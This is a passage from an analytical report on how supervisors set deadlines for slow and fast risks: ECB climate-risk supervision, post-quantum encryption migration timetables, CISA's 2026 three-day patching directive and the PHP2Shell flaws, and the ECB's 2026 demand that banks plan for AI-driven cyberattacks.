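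The British exercise tended to overstate losses by holding the loans fixed for 30 years, and to understate them by leaving out trading losses, migration and conflict.

Verfassungsblog's *On the ECB's New Supervisory Approach to Environmental and Climate-Related Risks* (2020) had earlier argued that the ECB's approach was unlikely to work because it asked banks to quantify risks that often can't be quantified simply. It called for more targeted guidance from the ECB instead, and acknowledged that this would make supervision more political. If so, better data will solve only part of the problem, and supervisors may have to wait a very long time for reliable loss estimates.

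The supervisors replied that they were building the ability to measure the risk. Elderson called the 2022 test "a crucial milestone", and the ECB said it would consider adding a severe downturn to later tests. The Bank of England said its exercise had already pushed firms to improve. Neither central bank presented its loss figures as a forecast.

According to Elderson, the share of banks with no practices for managing these risks fell from 25 per cent in 2022 to 5 per cent at the end of 2024, while the share with leading practices rose from 3 to 56 per cent. All of them now include climate risk in their stress tests, up from 41 per cent. These figures overstate banks' progress, though, because a bank counts as "leading" even if it applies its best practice to only some of its loans. Three-quarters still omit some important climate or nature-related risks from their own calculations of how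 much capital they need. In May 2026 Elderson wrote that such risks were "very likely being underestimated" (ESG Today's *ECB: Climate, Nature Risks "Very Likely Being Underestimated" by Banks* (2026)).

The defence is stronger for capital requirements than for the other deadlines. Supervisors needed an exercise to learn that estimates for the same customer could differ tenfold. But when the ECB first raised the subject with banks in 2019, it found that fewer than a quarter had considered how climate change affected their risk management. It could have set a deadline for a basic materiality assessment then, or with the 2020 guide, without knowing the likely losses. Instead, the first deadline was in 2023, and the first penalty came about five years after the guide.

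The ECB is using a similar sequence for its next requirement, under which banks must plan for the risks of the transition to a climate-neutral economy. It intended to hold informal talks with banks through 2026 and make a more formal assessment in 2027. It has also been reducing its older demands. Starling Insights reported that from October 2026 the ECB would review its outstanding measures by severity and age, and could drop those with little impact. This should free staff for serious problems, but it may also encourage banks to leave minor findings unresolved in the expectation that the ECB will eventually drop them.

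### A slow risk and fast-improving measurements

Five years from guidance to penalty is easier to defend for climate risk than it would be for AI. Elderson cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that insured losses from natural catastrophes grow by 5 to 7 per cent a year, which means they double every 10 to 14 years. Those losses are a rough guide to the growth of banks' risk, since they also rise when people build more houses on the coast. In the model in the first section, a risk that doubles every 12 years shortens the best deadline only from 12 months to about 11.7. The existing exposure still does harm every month, but it grows little during the wait.

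Estimates of climate risk changed much faster than the climate did. In 2021, half of the banks the ECB supervises thought they were materially exposed to climate and environmental risks, and by 2025 more than 90 per cent did. Central banks' estimate of how much world output could be lost if climate policy falters tripled within a few years, mostly because researchers improved their models. A supervisor who waited two years for better estimates therefore learned a good deal, while the risk itself grew by perhaps an eighth.

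If a risk doubled every six months, it would be sixteen times as large after those two years. An exercise that tested banks against current AI tools could be out of date before the supervisor sent its feedback letters. When the ECB wrote to banks about AI-driven cyberattacks in 2026, it set a four-month deadline. A short exercise could still help supervisors find banks that lack a complete list of their own systems, since that weakness lasts longer than any one generation of attackers' tools.

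## Quantum computers and encryption: a deadline for a capability of unknown date

Supervisors of climate risk could wait for better estimates because the risk grew slowly. The threat quantum computers pose to encryption may arrive suddenly, as the Year 2000 problem did, but nobody knows when. Preparing for it takes years, and attackers can collect encrypted data now to decrypt once a capable quantum computer exists.

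A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 rather than only one. It would be no better than an ordinary computer for most tasks, but it would be far faster at a few mathematical problems. Most secure communication depends on some of those problems being hard to solve.

### How a quantum computer would find a secret key

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, a bank multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Multiplying the primes takes a moment, but recovering them from a 2048-bit product, which has 617 digits, is far beyond any ordinary computer using published methods.

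In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer by finding the length of a repeating pattern. For example, to factor 15, one can use the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, which gives the two primes. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in one combined state, and Shor showed how to extract the pattern's length from it.

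A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key system. Quantum computers have much less of an advantage against the ciphers that computers use once they share a key. But an attacker who records the traffic today, including the opening exchange, could later use a quantum computer to recover that key and read everything that followed. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already recording traffic to decrypt later (NSA, 2026).

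Digital signatures, which prove who sent a payment or wrote a piece of software, rely on the same mathematics. They are safe until a quantum computer can break it, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature in the past. The remedy for both encryption and signatures is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and use problems for which nobody knows a practical quantum attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

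### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave a simple test for whether an organisation has enough time. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years that migration to new encryption takes, and Z the years until a machine can break the old kind. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7 years, and a quantum computer that can break the bank's old encryption arrives in 12. Since 10 + 7 is 17, the bank is five years short. Although it finishes migrating five years before the computer arrives, it sends some records under the old encryption until the end of year 7, and those must stay secret until year 17. An attacker who copied them can read them in year 12. Only records sent in the first two years stop being sensitive by then.

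The table keeps the same bank and changes the arrival date.

| Machine arrives in | Position of the bank | Records that attackers can read too early |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 years short | Those sent from five years before the migration began until it ends |
| 8 years | 9 years short | Those sent from two years before the migration began until it ends |
| 12 years | 5 years short | Those sent between the end of year 2 and the end of year 7 |
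| 17 years | Just in time | None |
| 20 years | 3 years to spare | None |

In the first row the machine also works for two years before the bank finishes, and during that time attackers could forge its signatures.

Nobody knows Z, so a supervisor has to think in probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine is equally likely to arrive at any time between 8 and 20 years from now. The bank then has a 75 per cent chance of being late, and its average delay, counting on-time cases as zero, is about 3.4 years. If it cuts migration from seven years to four, the chance falls to 50 per cent and the average delay to 1.5 years. Faster migration helps across most of the range, so the supervisor can justify asking for it without choosing a forecast.

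### The official dates, and those that moved in 2026

| Authority | Who should act | Earlier dates | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, draft plan of November 2024 | Users of its standards | After 2030 it advises against the weaker keys still allowed, including 2048-bit RSA | It disallows RSA and elliptic curves after 2035 |
| NSA, timetable begun in 2022 | US military and intelligence networks | New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, with some exceptions | 2035 |
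| US president, order of June 2026 | Civilian federal agencies | End of 2030 for agreeing keys and end of 2031 for signatures, in the most important systems | 2035 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 2025 | All large organisations | 2028 for assessments and plans, 2031 for priority systems | 2035 |
| EU member states' roadmap, June 2025 | Governments and important sectors | End of 2026 for first steps, end of 2030 for high-risk uses | 2035, for as many other systems as feasible |

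The 2035 deadlines are based more on how long the migration takes than on any forecast of when a quantum computer could break current encryption. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. The NSA allowed about 13 years when it announced its timetable in 2022. It also told operators to wait for the finished standards before installing the new algorithms, advice that a NIST mathematician welcomed in Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). The timetable therefore made the start of installation depend on the standards but set a fixed date for completion.

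Mosca's inequality shows that a 2035 deadline does little to protect long-lived secrets. A record sent in 2035 will stay secret for ten years only if no quantum computer can break its encryption before 2045. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that some experts expected such a machine in 10 to 20 years, or between 2034 and 2044. The deadline is therefore too late for ten-year secrets over that whole range, though it is adequate for ordinary signatures over nearly all of it. An earlier deadline for the most sensitive data makes sense, and most of the timetables have one.

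The clearest change in 2026 was President Trump's order, which brought the deadline for US agencies forward by four to five years for "high-value assets" and for systems whose failure could cause severe harm. Agencies had been working towards 2035 under a memorandum signed by President Biden. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, although headlines such as The Block's *Trump signs executive orders setting 2031 deadline for post-quantum migration* suggested that 2031 applied to everything. The order excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's timetable.

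The stated reason, quoted by The Block, was the risk of adversaries "collecting United States information now, and decrypting it later". That may explain why the deadline for key agreement comes a year before the one for signatures. The order also sets short-term milestones. According to Skadden's *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy* (2026), each agency must have a named migration lead within 30 days and produce a plan within 90. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation* describes this as a shift away from years of planning and standards work.

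The pressure increased in December 2026 because several AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other US agencies did not publish the details, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition at once, a month before the January purchasing deadline described in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Its guidance allows operators who cannot yet upgrade to use larger versions of the old algorithms, such as 3072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

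According to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026), Britain's NCSC kept the dates for all three stages, and Katharine Braddick, who heads the PRA, said regulators were concerned about recent developments in cryptographic research. Regulators urged banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans.

### A target that shrinks while the machines grow

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. They assumed error-prone qubits, so most of the machine would be used to correct errors. In May 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week, with hardware of the same quality. The number of qubits needed had therefore halved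 about every 17 months. In February 2026 the Australian company Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, though it needs links between distant qubits, which may be hard to build.

These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, so a supervisor who watched only the size of existing machines would have missed them. They also make a capability trigger hard to set. If a regulator in 2025 had tied migration to the first machine with a million qubits, the threshold would have looked too high within a year. Regulators also might not learn of such a machine until long after it was built, since a government that built one would have strong reasons to hide it.

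Forecasts of the arrival date have shifted too. The Star's *Europol body* (2025) reports that a forum of banks and central banks set up by the EU's police agency expected a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption in 10 to 15 years. In September 2026 Frank Elderson of the ECB said quantum computing could be widely available by 2030, according to Jornal Económico's *BCE adverte que o risco quântico para a criptografia é uma realidade* (2026). The two forecasts are hard to compare because quantum computers could be widely available and still too small to break an encryption key.

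There is little sign that the official end dates moved in response to any of this. Britain published its stages two months before Gidney's 2025 estimate and kept them afterwards. The EU roadmap came a month after the estimate and still ended in 2035. The American order did bring dates forward, but officials had known about the quoted reason for years. Google reacted more directly in March 2026 by setting a 2029 date for its own migration, citing the falling estimates among its reasons.

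If firms could not replace their encryption any faster, a fixed deadline can be reasonable even as the evidence changes about when quantum computers could break it. That defence is less convincing because most firms have not started.

### Banks at the beginning of the work

Migration has gone fastest where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Browser makers and large internet companies could switch on post-quantum key agreement without asking anyone to rebuild a system, and by late October 2025 it protected more than half of the human-generated web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network provider. Migration is harder for banks, which use encryption in cash machines, payment cards, links to other banks and software they bought long ago, and often have no complete list of these uses.

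*البنوك تستعد لدفع فاتورة سيبرانية بمليارات الدولارات* (Arnold, Foy and colleagues, 2026), a Financial Times report published in Arabic, says that only 8 per cent of the 85 EU banks the EBA surveyed in 2026 had an operational roadmap for migrating to quantum-resistant encryption. It also says that Hong Kong's regulator gave its banks an initial score of 2.3 out of 10 for readiness, and that half of them had no formal plan. Earlier in the year, a G7 group led by the US Treasury and the Bank of England had set 2035 as the date for the financial sector to finish, and authorities expected the sector to protect the most important areas by 2031.

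If the Europeans without a roadmap began in January 2027 and took seven years, they would finish at the end of 2033. That is before the final deadline but nearly three years after the start of 2031, so they would have to do the most important systems first. A bank that first spent two years on its plan would finish at the end of 2035, with no slack.

European supervisors have mostly urged banks to act without setting deadlines. In July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the largest banks about AI-driven cyberattacks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), added that the adoption of post-quantum cryptography "must start now" and promised a separate letter on quantum risk "in due course". The ECB had still not sent that second letter by early December, when Arnold and colleagues reported, citing a person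 familiar with the matter, that the ECB was preparing a letter to press banks to move faster and ask about their progress.

The Bank of England was blunter, telling lenders on 2 December to move as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Yet people familiar with the discussions told Arnold and colleagues that central banks and regulators were reluctant to bring the target dates forward because they feared causing panic.

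Boston Consulting Group estimated that upgrading quickly would cost banks $25 billion worldwide, compared with about $12 billion for a more orderly transition. Some executives also expected to need months just to understand the new warnings. But the ECB could act without setting one new date for everyone. It could give each bank its own timetable, as it did in its climate letters, beginning with the banks that have no list of where they use encryption. Asking only for progress reports, without dates, would be a weak use of a letter that banks have known about since July.

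### Waiting for the machine, or trusting young algorithms

With most risks, a supervisor who waits for the capability to appear leaves firms exposed for the time it takes to detect it plus the time firms need to prepare. With encryption, data sent before the capability appeared is also at risk. If a quantum computer that can break current encryption appeared tomorrow and a bank then needed seven years to migrate, attackers could read what the bank sent during those seven years and whatever they had copied before, which no later deadline could make secret again. The NSA also points out that some devices check their software with an algorithm that owners may be unable to change after purchase. A cash machine bought in 2027 with an old algorithm built in could still be in service in 2040.

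The objection to early deadlines is that the new algorithms are young. Mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries, but they have examined most post-quantum schemes closely for only a couple of decades. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. A bank that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have been less safe than one that had kept its existing encryption, because the attack needed no quantum computer.

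The objection gained force on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published mathematical results found with its unreleased AI models, including a quantum attack on the kind of structure that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. Both standards hide their secrets in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A group of cryptographers reviewed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed, and they expect others to improve the attack soon.

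The attack is impractical at present because even the smallest versions of the standards would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break, a number with over 300 digits. By comparison, breaking RSA with Gidney's method takes billions of the most resource-intensive operations. The reviewers therefore advised everyone to continue migrating, since delay would prolong reliance on systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

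That answers the case for waiting, but not the worry about committing to one algorithm. The CIRG reviewers recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. They also asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even less efficient ones. Google and Cloudflare had paired SIKE with a conventional algorithm in a 2019 experiment, so the later break of SIKE did not by itself expose the test traffic.

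The other remedy is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Agility shortens Y, the migration time in Mosca's inequality. If the bank in the example could change its encryption in one year instead of seven, 10 + 1 would be less than 12, and the bank could change again if the new algorithm failed. Supervisors can set early dates for the work that every algorithm requires, such as listing where a bank uses encryption and buying equipment with enough memory for later updates. They could then ask the bank to replace an algorithm in a working system and report how long it took. Supervisors need that measurement more urgently than another estimate of Z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption.

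## Patching orders: a separate clock for each software flaw

Replacing a bank's encryption takes years, but an administrator can often install a software patch in an afternoon. Patching is hard to regulate because researchers and software makers report thousands of new flaws a month, too many for a single deadline to cover. The US government therefore gives its agencies a separate deadline for each flaw. In June 2026 it cut the time allowed for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI.

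A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets somebody misuse it, for example to read private data or run commands on the machine. The maker releases a patch that corrects the mistake, and everyone who runs the program must then install it. Attackers also learn from the patch that the flaw exists and roughly where to look, so organisations need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. An organisation that installs it too late may already have an intruder in its systems, and the patch will not remove them. Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the software's maker does and can exploit it before a patch exists.

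### CISA and its earlier clocks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps protect the networks of civilian federal agencies. It can issue binding operational directives, which those agencies must obey by law. The directives do not cover national security systems or private companies, so banks answer to their own supervisors instead. CISA supervises the agencies fairly closely, scanning their internet-facing systems itself and requiring them to confirm every quarter which addresses they expose.

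CISA's 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw in an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a high-severity one. But a severity score measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone is attempting one. In 2021 CISA added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with a due date for each. The usual period was about two weeks, and *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) puts most of them between 14 and 21 days. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive did not penalise those that were late, so the dates were closer to targets than to deadlines.

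By 2026 CISA was shortening deadlines case by case. It gave agencies four days to patch one product for managing mobile phones (CRN, *CISA Orders Rapid Patching For 'Critical' Ivanti Mobile Management Flaw*) and less than the usual time to fix a flaw in help-desk software (The Record, *CISA shortens patch deadline for critical Ivanti, SolarWinds bugs*). Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, replaced both earlier directives and put the shorter periods into a published rule.

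CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as its reason that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. Two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, added in a blog post that AI helps both researchers and attackers find flaws, which greatly increases the number found. Faster attacks call for shorter deadlines, but the same staff need more time to fix more flaws. CISA therefore allowed much less time for a few flaws and much more for the rest.

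CISA also said the directive reflected priorities in an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The order may have given the directive political backing, but work on the directive must have begun earlier, because CISA had already discussed the new periods with several agencies.

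### Four questions and sixteen answers

The new clock depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- **Exposure.** Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- **Listing.** Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- **Automation.** Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Control.** Would a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal all the information on the system, rather than only some?

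CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every catalogued flaw, and the agency answers the first for each of its own systems. The four questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. Press accounts differ on which of them lead to three days. CyberScoop and the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, both give the example of a flaw that meets all four conditions, while 陳 describes two combinations of three. The full table appears in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people applying the directive. Rearranged to show the effect of listing, it reads:

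| Other conditions met | If CISA has not listed the flaw | If CISA has listed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| Exposure | 60 days | 14 days |
| Automation | 60 days | 14 days |
| Total control | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| Exposure and automation | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposure and total control | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Automation and total control | 60 days | 3 days and triage |
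| All three | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

Any three of the four conditions therefore trigger the three-day clock. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. "Triage" is a quick forensic check for signs that an intruder has already got in.

Listing a flaw shortens the period in seven of the eight rows and adds triage in the other. Among the rows that give a number of days, the largest drop is from 60 days to three, for a flaw that attackers can automate and use to take total control of an internal system.

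Suppose an agency learns on 1 March 2027 of a flaw in the public website where people apply for permits. The flaw would give an attacker total control, but each attack takes skilled manual work, and CISA has not listed the flaw. It meets two of the directive's conditions, public exposure and total control, so the repair is due by 15 March. On 5 March CISA learns of an attack elsewhere and lists the flaw. If the new period runs from the listing, the repair and triage are both due by 8 March. The agency could also take the website off the internet, which would leave only two conditions met and put the flaw back in the 14-day group. The directive allows for such changes, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

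The second flaw is in a file server that outsiders cannot reach. Attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, so the agency has until 30 April to fix it. If CISA lists this flaw on 5 March too, the deadline becomes 8 March, more than seven weeks earlier, and the same engineers have two urgent repairs to finish by that date.

The three days include weekends and any time spent on triage. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, an agency has two hours from the listing to determine whether it needs triage. Within a day, the agency should save any evidence that would be lost when a machine is switched off, and only then install the patch. A report on its findings is due within 72 hours.

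### A second timetable for the directive itself

Agencies needed time to switch to three-day repairs, so the directive also sets fixed milestones. They had to start updating their policies immediately and update their processes for repairing ordinary flaws within 60 days, by 9 August. They must meet the new repair periods within 180 days, by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its providers to adopt matching rules. Other contractors must comply only if their contracts require it.

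The 180 days give agencies time to arrange staff, contracts and a list of exposed systems. After that, each repair has its own deadline. Without the preparation time, meeting a three-day deadline would have depended mostly on whether an agency already had a good list.

CISA takes a different approach to equipment that its maker no longer supports, which may never get another patch. In February 2026 it gave agencies three months to identify such devices at the edge of their networks, a year to begin removing them and 18 months to finish, according to Washington Technology's *CISA orders agencies to patch and replace end-of-life devices, citing active exploitation* (2026). Buying and installing replacements takes far longer than installing a patch, so CISA used milestones even though it had found that attackers were already exploiting these devices widely.

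### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The new periods were tested before they became compulsory. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could find a way to exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to help turn them into working attacks and told PHP's maintainers. Two of the bugs, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

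| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws. |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release patches. CISA urges everyone to install them at once but has seen no attacks. |
| 24 October | Decoy servers record attackers successfully running commands. |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws. |
| 29 October | Repairs are due at civilian federal agencies. |

No patching deadline could have helped on 17 October, because the patch came out four days later. But CISA was slow to list the flaws by its own standard. A spokesperson told Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, that CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation as "active". By that test, the flaws qualified nine days before CISA listed them. CISA may not have known of the first attempt when it happened, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days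 Before Patches*, had reported it by 22 October. The detection lag was nine days and the lead time was three, so the exposure time was 12 days, and the deadline controlled only the last three.

CISA had some reason for caution. Two well-known security companies announced successful attacks, then withdrew their claims. The best public evidence came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, whose decoy servers recorded 35 commands by intruders on 24 October, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026). Karimi warned, however, that the decoys' configuration favoured the attackers.

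The matrix would have depended less on this evidence. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reported that CISA had already described the flaws on 21 October as allowing outsiders to run code on any PHP installation that served web requests. If CISA had also rated them as easy to automate and as giving total control, public web servers would have met three conditions without a listing. Repairs would then have been due on 24 October, counting from the release of the patches, which was five days before the actual deadline. Under the matrix, other conditions can trigger the shortest deadline while officials are still looking for proof of an attack, whereas the bank capital rules relied on one indicator and failed when it moved too late.

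The results are harder to judge. By 27 October, administrators had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible online to the company Censys, or about a quarter. Most of these services are outside the US government, and Greig found that it was unclear how many federal systems use PHP. No mass break-in followed, although the Israeli company Dream reported a separate series of exploits that took over more than 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. Patching alone cannot explain why there was no mass break-in, because three-quarters of the services had not been patched. The attack was probably harder to carry out on ordinary servers than people first feared. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been an emergency or an overreaction, much as people had asked about the Year 2000 problem.

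### Can a shorter clock produce more repairs?

Critics of the directive doubt that agencies can work this fast. Wiley Rein called the periods "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Setting a deadline does not give an agency more engineers, and an untested patch can take down a service just as an attack can. During the PHP scare, dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline to protect their servers, as CISA advised for systems that could not be updated immediately.

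CISA replies that the matrix relaxes the deadlines for less urgent repairs, which Butera said should "free up some time" for the urgent ones. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

The figures come from a single agency and show the number of flaws, not the work each one takes. A single flaw in a common product may affect hundreds of machines. Suppose an agency has 900 vulnerable servers and enough staff to patch 100 a day, but routine repairs take up 70 per cent of their time. In three days, they can patch 90 servers if they continue the routine work and 300 if they drop it. CISA is right that deferral helps, since it more than triples the number of urgent repairs. But 600 servers would remain unpatched, with no routine work left to defer. To finish in three days, the agency would need to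 automate its patching, bring in more people or disconnect machines.

The saving may also be smaller than the 60 per cent suggests. In the matrix, a flaw can wait for the next upgrade only if it is unlisted and on a system that outsiders cannot reach. Neither earlier directive set a deadline for such flaws, because the 2019 one covered internet-facing systems and the 2021 one covered listed flaws. Deferral therefore frees staff only where an agency's own policy required these repairs sooner. Many policies probably did, and the new directive makes agencies revise them, but CISA's figures do not show how many hours this saves. CISA relaxed its own rules most clearly for some flaws on public systems, which agencies used to have 15 or 30 days to fix and now have 60.

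Data from outside government suggest that capacity is a serious constraint. In its 2026 report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days, about three times the usual federal period. This doesn't show that CISA's deadlines failed, because they don't bind most organisations. The lower percentage also doesn't necessarily mean that organisations did less work. If a company repaired 38 of 100 listed flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next, its rate would fall from 38 to 26 per cent even though it had repaired one more flaw. But its unrepaired flaws would still rise from 62 to 111, and a shorter official deadline would not by itself reduce that number.

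Putting off repairs becomes riskier as AI improves. The PHP bugs seemed harmless in 2024 but became urgent two years later, although the code hadn't changed, because researchers with better tools found a way to use them. The same could happen to a flaw that an agency defers today. Under the matrix, a new rating or listing moves a flaw to a shorter clock, but an AI system that finds uses for many old flaws at once would make much of the backlog urgent in the same week. An agency that had used the quiet months to clear its older flaws would have fewer to repair. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* points out that CISA has committed to regular reviews based on data. It would be useful to publish the share of flaws that move from a slow clock to a fast one.

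Some of the delay comes from working out what to patch and how. When the PHP patches came out, operators spent the day figuring out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right version and how to check that it had installed correctly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An agency with an accurate list of its software could have spent those hours on repairs. The directive helps by requiring agencies to continuously identify and tag their exposed systems. It can do less for the millions of websites that run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably cannot update them. Within three days, those owners can only take the site offline, shield it with a filter that may fail, or leave it exposed.

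## Banks and AI-driven cyberattacks in 2026: a four-month deadline and its alternatives

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. US officials briefed the heads of banks about it. A patching deadline usually runs from the date someone learns of a particular flaw. Mythos raised the prospect that attackers with similar tools would find many flaws at once in software that banks had run for years, and no supervisor could list those flaws in advance.

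In July the ECB gave the largest euro-area banks until 31 October to submit a plan for dealing with AI-driven cyberattacks. Canepa, reporting for Reuters, called this more prescriptive than what other major central banks had done. The deadline applied only to the plan, and each bank chose its own dates for the repairs.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos, and US officials brief bank chiefs. |
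| Spring | The ECB meets banks to hear their views. |
| May | The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issue a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. |
| 10 June | CISA announces three-day repairs for the most dangerous flaws at US agencies. |
| 7 July | The ECB writes to banks, and the European Systemic Risk Board publishes a warning. |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release emergency patches for flaws that researchers had exploited with the help of AI. |
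| 31 October | The banks' plans are due. |
| 9 November | The ECB tells euro-area finance ministers that it is assessing the plans. |
| 19 November | The ECB announces its capital requirements and priorities for 2027. |
| 7 December | The ECB is still assessing the plans. |

### What the ECB asked for

The ECB sent its letter to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. Buch wrote that new AI models can find flaws and produce working attacks at unprecedented speed, which shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use against banks. She thought the risks were mostly old ones that had become faster and larger, and that they would outlast any single tool.

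The plan had to set out concrete measures and give the resources, people responsible and timeline for each. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and in greater volume, improve their monitoring, and check whether their controls over suppliers still suited the threat. They were to start with systems reachable from the internet. Longer-term work included replacing equipment that its makers no longer support, dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and rehearsing recovery from an attack. An annex suggested actions in each area "for consideration", so a bank could leave some out and still submit a complete plan.

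The ECB based its request on DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, and created no new rule. It could therefore act quickly, without a consultation or a vote in parliament, and it had the plans within seven months of the Mythos announcement. But DORA's general duties did not set a number of days for repairing a particular flaw, and neither did Buch's letter.

It also named no penalty for a late or thin plan. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as having a penalty, so by their definition 31 October was closer to a target. The ECB has stronger powers, but it used them slowly over climate risk. ABANCA received its binding decision eight months after the date it had missed, and then had another four months to comply. If the ECB moved at the same pace against a bank that submitted an empty plan in October 2026, the binding decision would come in about July 2027 and the new deadline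 would fall at the end of October 2027, a year and a half after Anthropic withheld Mythos.

Buch also told banks to fix "without delay" the security weaknesses that supervisors had already found through inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 stress test of banks' resilience to cyberattacks. The ECB hardly needed a plan for these, since its own staff had identified them. Oddly, the letter set a deadline for a document about future repairs but none for fixing these known weaknesses. Individual findings may have had their own deadlines, but a common final date for fixing the most serious ones would have been easy to justify and hard to meet with paperwork alone.

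### Comparing the banks' plans

Each plan went to the bank's Joint Supervisory Team, which is made up of the ECB and national staff who supervise that bank all year. The team was to discuss the plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans in a "horizontal analysis" and share its conclusions with the banks.

Invented plans from four banks illustrate how such a comparison is useful. Each bank states how long it takes to repair a serious flaw in an internet-facing system and what it intends to achieve.

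| Bank | Repair time now | Target | Date for reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 days | 4 days | March 2027 |
| B | 30 days | 5 days | April 2027 |
| C | 14 days | 3 days | January 2027 |
| D | 28 days | "Industry best practice" | December 2028 |

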